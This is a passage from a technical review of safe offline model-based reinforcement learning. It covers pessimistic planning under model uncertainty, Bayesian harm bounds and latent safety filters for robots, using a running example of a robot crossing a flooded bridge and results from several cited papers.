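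*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps MOReL's dead end but gives it a reward of zero instead of a large negative one. An imagined rollout stops when it reaches an unreliable state. Stopping early is unattractive when the robot earns positive rewards for moving forward. But in the bridge example every reward is zero or a penalty, so a rollout that stops at the flood scores zero and looks better than the detour, which scores −10. Engineers would have to shift the rewards or assign a low value to stopping.

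### Did pessimism cause the gains?

If pessimism works by guarding against model errors, a method should do at least as well with a perfect model as with a learned one. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and leaving everything else the same. The uncertainty penalty is then zero. They compared MOBILE, a leading method that uses such a penalty, with their own method, RAVL. The table shows average scores over three logs for each robot.

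| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true simulator | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 85 | 76 | 85 | 88 |
| Hopper | 108 | 32 | 101 | 103 |
| Walker2d | 98 | 8 | 95 | 97 |

With a perfect model, MOBILE's scores collapsed on two of the three robots. Sims and colleagues trace this to the way such methods estimate values. Training updates the estimated value of an action $a$ in state $s$ using the estimate for the next state:

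$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \pi(s')\big).$$

Imagined rollouts start from logged states and last only a few steps, so that errors don't build up. Suppose they last five steps, and some state takes at least five to reach from any logged state. That state appears as a next state $s'$ at the end of rollouts but never as the state $s$ where a transition starts, so training uses its estimated value but never corrects it. If the initial estimate is too high, the policy learns to move toward that state, and the overestimate spreads to the states that lead to it.

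In a small two-dimensional environment, Sims and colleagues reproduced the collapse with perfect dynamics. They then solved the problem completely by putting in the correct values for only the unreachable states, which were 0.4% of the states that came up in training. RAVL achieves a similar effect without knowing the correct values. It trains several value estimates and uses the lowest one, which is usually low where the estimates have had no training.

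On this account, uncertainty penalties raise scores largely by accident. States that rollouts barely reach tend to be far from the logged data, where networks also disagree, so penalizing disagreement happens to lower those states' values. The imagined rewards support this explanation because they stayed below 10 and were no larger than the real ones. Model errors could account for the estimated values only if they produced rewards of around $10^8$.

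These results weaken the benchmark evidence for pessimism about models, but they don't show that it is useless. Sims and colleagues note that models of the standard test robots are already highly accurate, and that model error is a separate problem that may matter more elsewhere. Where it does, they recommend combining both kinds of penalty. They also extend their conclusion to every method whose penalty disappears with a perfect model, including MOReL. But Kidambi and colleagues trained MOReL's policies with a different algorithm, natural policy gradient, so the explanation may apply less directly to their results. None of these benchmarks includes a hazard as rare and severe as a fall from the bridge.

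### Bounding harm without knowing the true model

Bayesian proposals replace the ensemble with an explicit set of hypotheses and a prior probability for each. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues (2024) want to bound the probability that a proposed action causes harm under the true hypothesis, which is unknown. A system could then reject any action whose bound is too high.

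Let $w(h)$ be the prior probability of hypothesis $h$, $P(h|D)$ its probability after seeing data $D$, and $H_h(a)$ the probability that action $a$ causes harm if $h$ is true. Call the true hypothesis $h^*$. One can derive such a bound in two steps:

1. Show that the true hypothesis seldom loses much of its probability. The quantity $1/P(h^*|D)$ starts at $1/w(h^*)$, and if $h^*$ is true, it doesn't rise on average as data arrive. A non-negative quantity with this property has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, $P(h^*|D)$ always stays above $\delta\, w(h^*)$.
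2. Keep every hypothesis whose current probability is above $\delta\, w(h^*)$, and use the one that gives the action the highest probability of harm.

The true hypothesis is then among those kept, so with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every action and at all times,

$$H_{h^*}(a) \;\le \max_{h:\; P(h|D) > \delta w(h^*)} H_h(a).$$

Unlike conformal prediction, this doesn't need exchangeable data, so the bound still holds when a planner chooses where to go.

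The engineers gave a 90% probability to the flooded bridge being as safe as the dry one, and 10% to it being as dangerous as ice. With $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold for dismissing the dangerous hypothesis is 0.05 × 10% = 0.5%. Its probability falls below that after five safe crossings, whereas a planner that uses the average risk would start crossing after three. The extra caution ensures that, if the bridge really is dangerous, there is at most a 5% chance of ever dismissing the danger.

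The bound requires the true hypothesis to have some prior weight. If $w(h^*) = 0$, its weight stays zero whatever the data, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight by the likelihood. Suppose the flood sweeps away one robot in twenty, a rate that neither of the engineers' hypotheses allows. The engineers will probably see five safe crossings and drop the dangerous hypothesis. They would then lose an average of 50 points on every later crossing.

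Engineers also don't know $w(h^*)$, so they have to assume a lower limit for it. Lowering this limit keeps more hypotheses in the set, and a very rich set may include one that predicts disaster for almost any action. The maximum is also hard to compute. The bound doesn't hold for an ensemble of five networks unless one of them is close to the truth.

The harm also needs a definition that can be evaluated under every hypothesis. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) removes this need with an idealised agent that avoids anything that has never happened before, whether good or bad. The agent maximises its worst-case expected reward over a set of world models, and a pessimism setting controls the set's size.

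For any event that has not happened yet, there can be a world model that matches the real world until the event occurs and then gives the lowest possible reward forever. As with the two worlds that share a log, data from before the event cannot distinguish this model from the real world, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps the model in its set and avoids the event. Cohen and Hutter show that their agent avoids causing any unprecedented event in a chosen complexity class with arbitrarily high probability. The complexity limit matters because an event that takes a very long program to describe may have too little prior weight for the agent to consider it.

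The proof covers environments far more complicated than finite-state ones, but Cohen and Hutter give no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind. Their agent is tractable only when its set of world models is very simple.

### The cost of never crossing

Under all these forms of pessimism, the robot takes the detour when the bridge floods, provided it recognises the flood as unfamiliar. It learns nothing about the flooded bridge by taking the detour, so it faces the same uncertainty at the next flood and makes the same choice.

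Suppose the bridge floods on 50 trips a year but is as safe flooded as dry. The robot would lose 500 points a year by always taking the detour and about 5 by crossing. After ten years, avoiding an added danger that didn't exist has lost it nearly 5,000 points, as many as five falls would. Its record still looks perfect because it never falls.

A company with spare robots could do better by testing the bridge. With the engineers' prior of 90% safe and 10% dangerous, consider a plan of crossing until the first fall and then always taking the detour. If the bridge is safe, the plan saves 9.9 points per flooded trip. If it is dangerous, the plan loses one robot after two crossings on average, which is about 980 points worse than two detours. Over $N$ flooded trips, the expected gain is roughly

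$$0.9 \times 9.9\,N - 0.1 \times 980 \approx 8.9N - 98,$$

which is positive after about a dozen trips. A planner that considers only the worst hypothesis would never run this test.

The calculation changes if there is only one robot, or if the fall could injure someone below. In either case, a permanent detour may be reasonable. The calculation also does not help when nobody can justify a figure such as 90%.

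How a planner treats unknown states matters a great deal. As Kidambi and colleagues note, older exploration algorithms such as R-MAX also separated known from unknown states, but they didn't do so to plan pessimistically. R-MAX gives unknown states the highest possible reward so that the agent visits them and learns. On the flooded bridge, it would send the robot into the water.

### Getting evidence without the risk

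One way to reduce this drawback is safe exploration, in which the agent extends its experience in small steps that it can undo. The robot could cross first in 2 centimetres of water, measure how far it drifts, and continue to 4 centimetres only if the drift leaves a wide margin to the edge. This works well if the danger grows gradually with depth, but it fails if the middle span gives way suddenly, because the drift in shallow water doesn't predict that. The engineers therefore have to assume that the danger is gradual, or show it by other means.

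Collecting data in other ways can be much safer than crossing the bridge. Suppose an inspection passes 99% of sound bridges but only 5% of dangerous ones. If the flooded bridge passes, the probability that it is dangerous falls from 10% to about 0.6%, and the expected risk of a fall is about 0.3%. The inspection lowers the probability of danger more than four safe crossings would, without requiring the robot to cross. The cautious rule with a threshold of 0.5% would still keep the dangerous hypothesis, so it would require another inspection. But if both inspections used the same faulty sensor, the second would add little.

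The robot could also ask a person. Cohen and Hutter let their agent hand over control to a mentor, who may be a human. The mentor's actions set precedents, so the agent can learn to do things it would never have tried alone. Their agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, so pessimism doesn't have to leave an agent useless.

This moves the risk of the first crossing to the mentor without removing it. If the mentor knows that the bridge is sound, the robot learns this safely. If the mentor is guessing, the robot may fall while the mentor is controlling it. If the mentor always takes the detour, a robot that only matches the mentor will take it too.

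Asking for advice can be worthwhile even if the robot never learns to decide for itself. Suppose a warden can see whether the bridge is intact, and each call carries a 2-point penalty. If the bridge has a 90% chance of being safe, a robot that calls before every flooded trip and follows the advice loses about 3.1 points on average, compared with 10 for always taking the detour. But if the robot's model misclassifies the flood as rain, the robot will cross without asking.

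## Can checks during operation catch what the model misses?

Checks during operation can catch some of a world model's mistakes. To prevent a failure, the warning has to come while the robot can still avoid it, and the robot needs a recovery action that works from its current situation. The check also has to use some evidence that doesn't come from the model. If the model mistakes a flood for rain, any check that relies only on the model's predictions will make the same mistake.

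The usual check is a safety filter, which examines each proposed action and replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state. The proposals can come from a planner, a trained policy or a human operator, so engineers can add a filter to an existing system.

### How a safety filter works

Suppose the bridge bends in the middle and has no railing, so a robot that can't stop before the bend drives off the edge. The robot travels at 2 metres per second. Each second of full braking takes 2 metres per second off its speed on a dry deck, but only 0.2 on ice. A filter for this robot needs four steps:

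1. Define failure with a margin $\ell(s)$ that is negative in every failure state. Here it can be the distance to the edge in metres.
2. Compute how close to failure the robot will come from each state if it does its best to stay safe. With $f(s,a)$ as the next state, this is
$$V(s) = \min\big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\big\}.$$
3. Predict the state that follows the proposed action, and allow the action if $V$ is above a small threshold $\delta$ there.
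4. Otherwise, substitute the action that leads to the highest $V$.

The value $V$ is a minimum over time rather than the usual sum of rewards, so good steps later cannot make up for a failure.

A negative $V$ means that the robot will fail whatever it does, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. *Learning Barrier Certificates* calls states "irrecoverable" if they are still safe but failure is already inevitable. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) calls the full set of states from which failure is inevitable the "backward reachable tube".

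A robot is 3 metres from the edge of the bridge. On a dry deck it can stop within 1 metre, so $V$ is 2. On ice it needs 10 metres, so $V$ is −7 and the robot will go over the edge, even though it is still on the bridge. A filter that assumes a dry deck starts braking about 1 metre from the edge. On ice, the robot would then leave the bridge at 1.9 metres per second.

### Filters inside a world model

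Engineers can't write down a margin or compute $V$ exactly for camera images. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes how to approximate both with latent states. A classifier learns the margin from recordings with failure labels. Reinforcement learning then estimates $V$ and a recovery policy from imagined rollouts, which lasted at most 20 or 30 steps in the paper's experiments.

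The filter can inherit a mistake from each part of this system. The encoder may leave a hazard out of the latent state, the classifier may miss a kind of failure that the recordings lack, and the model may predict a harmless outcome for a dangerous action. Seo and colleagues show the last problem with a simulated car that must avoid two areas. The training data contained no recordings of the car entering one of them. The model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place when it drove in, so the prediction did not trigger the filter.

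One defence is to check a whole region of possible next states instead of a single prediction. *Learning Barrier Certificates* allows an exploratory action only if every state in the region passes the check, and otherwise uses a safeguard policy. This method had no safety violations during training on four simulated balancing tasks, whereas methods that learn safety from failures needed at least 80 unsafe runs even on a simple pendulum. But the tasks had only two to four state variables, and training began with a policy that was already safe. The safety argument also fails if the true next state lies outside the predicted region, as it would on an icy deck if the region covered only dry decks.

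### Treating unfamiliar states as failures

Seo and colleagues extend the definition of failure to include predictions that the model can't make reliably. They train an ensemble to predict the next latent state and use its disagreement $u$ to measure epistemic uncertainty. The margin becomes

$$\min\big\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\big\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. It is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if $u$ exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$. Because the computation of $V$ uses this margin, the filter also avoids states from which the robot could no longer get back to familiar ones.

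The uncertainty estimate has to depend on the action as well as the state, because a model may predict a familiar-looking future after an unfamiliar action. In one test with the simulated car, the training data contained no failures. A filter that measured only the familiarity of the predicted state recognised 56% of the states from which failure was inevitable. Measuring the familiarity of the state and action together raised this to 87%, and using ensemble disagreement raised it to 95%.

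They choose $\epsilon$ using conformal prediction on held-out runs. For a block-pulling task, they took the 95th percentile of the uncertainty values in each of 100 held-out runs and set $\epsilon$ to the 96th smallest of these percentiles. A new run of the same kind then has at least a 95% chance of staying within $\epsilon$ on at least 95% of its steps.

This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data, but not how many dangerous unfamiliar transitions the filter misses, because no examples of those were available for calibration. In the car test, raising $\epsilon$ by 0.3 cut the share of doomed states that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%.

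In the block-pulling task, a simulated robot arm had to remove the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the results over 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and high uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

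The new filter halved the failures, but it replaced more than a third of the actions and the arm still failed one time in five. Seo and colleagues also compared it with the softer form of pessimism, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty during training. A policy trained that way failed 63% of the time. Adding the filter reduced this to 26%, but a third of the attempts were then left unfinished.

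On a real robot arm, the researchers replayed 50 recordings in which a Jenga tower had collapsed. The tower still fell in 82% of the replays with the filter for known failures, and in 8% with the new filter. The tower was always arranged as in the training data, though, and the recorded actions did not respond to the filter's corrections.

Treating uncertainty as failure helps most when recorded failures are scarce. The clearest evidence comes from a car that had to avoid a round obstacle. With no unsafe recordings, the filter that guarded only against known failures did no better than guessing at telling safe states from those where failure was unavoidable. The new filter, which also treats uncertainty as failure, averaged 84% accuracy across the two groups. Once failures made up 6.7% of the recorded states, both filters reached 97%. With about 1% failures, the known-failure filter kept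 the car safe when it started from 98% of all possible states, and the new filter from 97%. For the hardest starting states, the figures were 63% for the known-failure filter and 82% for the new one.

Seo and colleagues do not claim that their filter guarantees safety. Predictions can be wrong even in familiar regions, and a separate ensemble may not reflect the world model's own uncertainty. As with other ensemble methods, the filter's warnings can also weaken while the real error grows.

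### Adjusting the filter when predictions fail

A robot can also measure its model's errors directly, by comparing each prediction with what the camera shows a moment later. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use these errors to make a filter more cautious:

1. After each action, measure the distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder infers from the new image.
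2. Use the errors so far in the run to choose a radius that should contain 80% of them. If an error falls outside the radius, raise the target by 4 percentage points for the next step; if it falls inside, lower the target by 1 point.
3. Consider every latent state within this radius of the next prediction, up to a cap set from earlier calibration runs.
4. Search for the state in this region with the lowest $V$, and use that value to decide whether to intervene.

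The changes in the second step cancel out when one in five errors falls outside the radius. The filter starts each run with the largest radius the cap allows because it has no errors to learn from yet.

In one test, a simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The ensemble's disagreement hardly changed, because all its members made similar wrong predictions, and the car hit an obstacle. But the observed prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and with the new filter, the car steered away in time.

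The car also crashed when using ACoFi, the filter from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*. ACoFi adjusts its threshold using the gap between the estimated safety value and the target used to train it. Both came from the same wrong model, so the gap could be small even while the real car was in danger.

Cao and Bansal then tested a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With only the model's ordinary errors, their error-based filter had the fewest failures. When they disrupted the model's timing or delayed its camera images, Seo and colleagues' filter had fewer failures than theirs, but it treated so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate under these conditions.

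In 480 runs on a real arm, four filters were compared on recordings of successful and failed attempts to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived ten frames late, about two thirds of a second, the new filter rescued twice as many failed throws as the next best one. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the filter of Seo and colleagues also rescued many throws, because the movement was unfamiliar to the ensemble. The two kinds of evidence can therefore be used to detect partly different mistakes.

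Cao and Bansal prove that, with probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius is at most

$$\alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)+\lambda}{T\lambda}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\lambda$ sets how quickly the radius adapts, $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ is the share of steps in a calibration run that may exceed the cap, and $T$ is the number of steps. With the settings from the real arm, a run of 100 steps has at least a 75% chance of keeping this share below 62%. This bound is so loose that the evidence for the filter comes almost entirely from the experiments. The bound also counts all steps equally, so the misses could include every dangerous step.

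The theorem assumes that deployment resembles the calibration runs, but Cao and Bansal note that the filter can break this assumption by taking recovery actions absent from those runs. They also state that the method gives no formal safety guarantee and is reactive, meaning it can respond only after a prediction has gone wrong.

### When the filter refuses safe actions

A filter that refuses every action prevents every accident that an action could cause, so evaluating a filter requires both its failure rate and the number of safe actions it refuses. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, attribute some of these unnecessary refusals to the latent state. If the encoder gives a safe situation and a dangerous one nearly the same latent state, the filter has to treat them alike.

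To measure this, they divide latent states and actions into cells of similar cases. The "overlap" is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a dangerous one. If a filter makes one decision per cell, it must refuse every cell that contains a dangerous transition to avoid all the recorded dangers. It therefore refuses at least this share of the safe transitions too.

Researchers tested three designs for a safety filter in a simulated maze. A planner pushed a ball towards a goal past a block visible only in the camera images, and braking replaced any action the filter refused. In the first design, a safety classifier used the planner's latent state. In the second, the world model also trained on the safety labels. The third left the world model unchanged and added a separate encoder trained only on those labels. Conformal calibration set each filter to accept about 2% of dangerous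 actions.

| | Planner's latent state | Jointly trained | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Dangerous actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Dangers caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs ending in a collision | 4% | 1% | 7% |

All three filters came close to the 2% target, but the two that shared the planner's encoder missed far more of the dangers caused by the block. Most dangers came from the walls, so good results on the walls hid the errors on the block.

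To confirm the cause, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state gave the same result for both scenes in every pair, because the encoder had discarded the block even though it was in the images. With the separate encoder, the filter accepted the action in the safe scene and rejected it in the dangerous one in 86% of pairs.

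With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and collisions fell from 48% of runs to 7%. That was still the highest collision rate of the three filters, partly because the other two stopped the ball so often. The study covers one maze and one world model, and the 2% bound applies to the random actions in the data, not to the actions a planner proposes.

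A filter could easily refuse too many crossings to be worth using on the bridge. The pooled model's planner always crosses, with an average loss of 0.6 per trip, and perfect knowledge of the ice would reduce this to 0.11. A filter that caught all the ice would still raise the average loss if it also sent the robot on the detour in more than about 5% of dry conditions. A company with only one robot might accept the higher average loss.

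A target based on the share of dangers missed can also mislead when failures happen partly by chance. About 10 of the 60 falls in the log occurred on dry crossings that looked like any other. A filter allowed to miss only 2% of falls would have to refuse most dry crossings, although each has only a 1 in 10,000 risk of a fall.

### Switching to a safe policy

Another kind of check compares the planner's action with that of a policy trained to be safe. SPOWL, introduced in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025), uses the planner's action only if its estimated reward is at least as high as that of the safe policy's action and its estimated safety cost is no higher. Otherwise, it uses the safe policy's action.

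Early in training, the estimated costs are high, so a strict, fixed safety limit would reject almost every plan and the robot would learn little. SPOWL instead requires only that a plan improve on the current safe policy, so the standard rises as that policy gets better.

After 5 million training steps on a navigation task with a simulated point robot, SPOWL earned a reward of 26.9 with an average safety cost of 1.5 per episode. TD-MPC2, a planner without safety terms, earned 27.5 with a safety cost of 52.3. On a harder version of the task, SPOWL's reward fell further behind, at 13.7 compared with 27.4 for TD-MPC2, while its safety cost was 4.8 compared with 179. Planning supplied over 60% of SPOWL's actions.

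These are good results for average safety, but the check isn't independent of the model. SPOWL learns both value estimates and the world model together from the same experience, and the safe policy acts on the same latent state. If that state leaves out the ice, the planner and the safe policy may both choose to cross, and the comparison won't reveal the danger.

SPOWL also learned from violations. On the easier task, its average cost during training was 0.0133 per step, or about 66,500 over 5 million steps. Latyshev and colleagues list violations early in training as a limitation.

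### Would a check work on the icy bridge?

A robot travelling at 2 metres per second on ice needs the warning at least 10 metres before the bend. Observed errors may come too late, because a robot rolling straight at a steady speed moves almost the same way on ice as on a dry deck. The model's predictions look accurate until the robot tries to brake or turn. The slippery zone in Cao and Bansal's test was easier to detect because the car sped up as soon as it entered.

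The robot could check for ice by braking briefly when it reaches the deck. The model would predict that braking for a tenth of a second slows the robot by 0.2 metres per second, but on ice it would slow by only 0.02. If the bend is 12 metres away, the robot can still stop in time. If the bend is only 5 metres away, the test comes too late, and the robot has to slow down before it reaches the bridge. Testing the brakes on the bank isn't enough, because the deck may be icy when the bank is not.

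The recovery action has to work on ice too. A robot braking fully from 2 metres per second can't stop in time if it is within 10 metres of the edge, but one that enters at 0.5 metres per second can stop in about 60 centimetres. Mootz and colleagues simulated their recovery action 2,500 times, and the ball always stopped without a later collision. The bridge engineers would need to run similar tests on real ice, perhaps in a car park, because a simulator with the wrong friction would make the wrong action look safe.

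Stopping isn't always safe either. Mootz and colleagues require the recovery to end in a set of states where the robot can remain without failing. A robot can meet this condition by standing still on level ice, but not on a flooded bridge while the water rises. Seo and colleagues make the robot halt and ask for human help if even its recovery action leads to high uncertainty. That is sensible for an arm beside a Jenga tower, but on the flooded bridge it helps only if the robot halts before it enters the water.

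Finally, the check needs evidence that can show when the model is wrong. A separate encoder can recover what the planner's encoder dropped, but not what the camera failed to record. Observed prediction errors add new information about the world, although the robot still measures them through the model's own encoder. A thermometer or a warden on the bank can supply information that the model never had.

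Suppose the robot's model misses the ice on 20% of icy trips, and half of those crossings end in a fall. The risk of a fall on an icy trip is then 10%. Now add a thermometer that misses the ice on 10% of icy trips. If its errors are independent of the model's, both miss the ice on 2% of icy trips, and the risk drops to 1%. But if the thermometer misses the ice only when the model also misses it, both miss it on 10% of icy trips, and the risk drops only to 5%.
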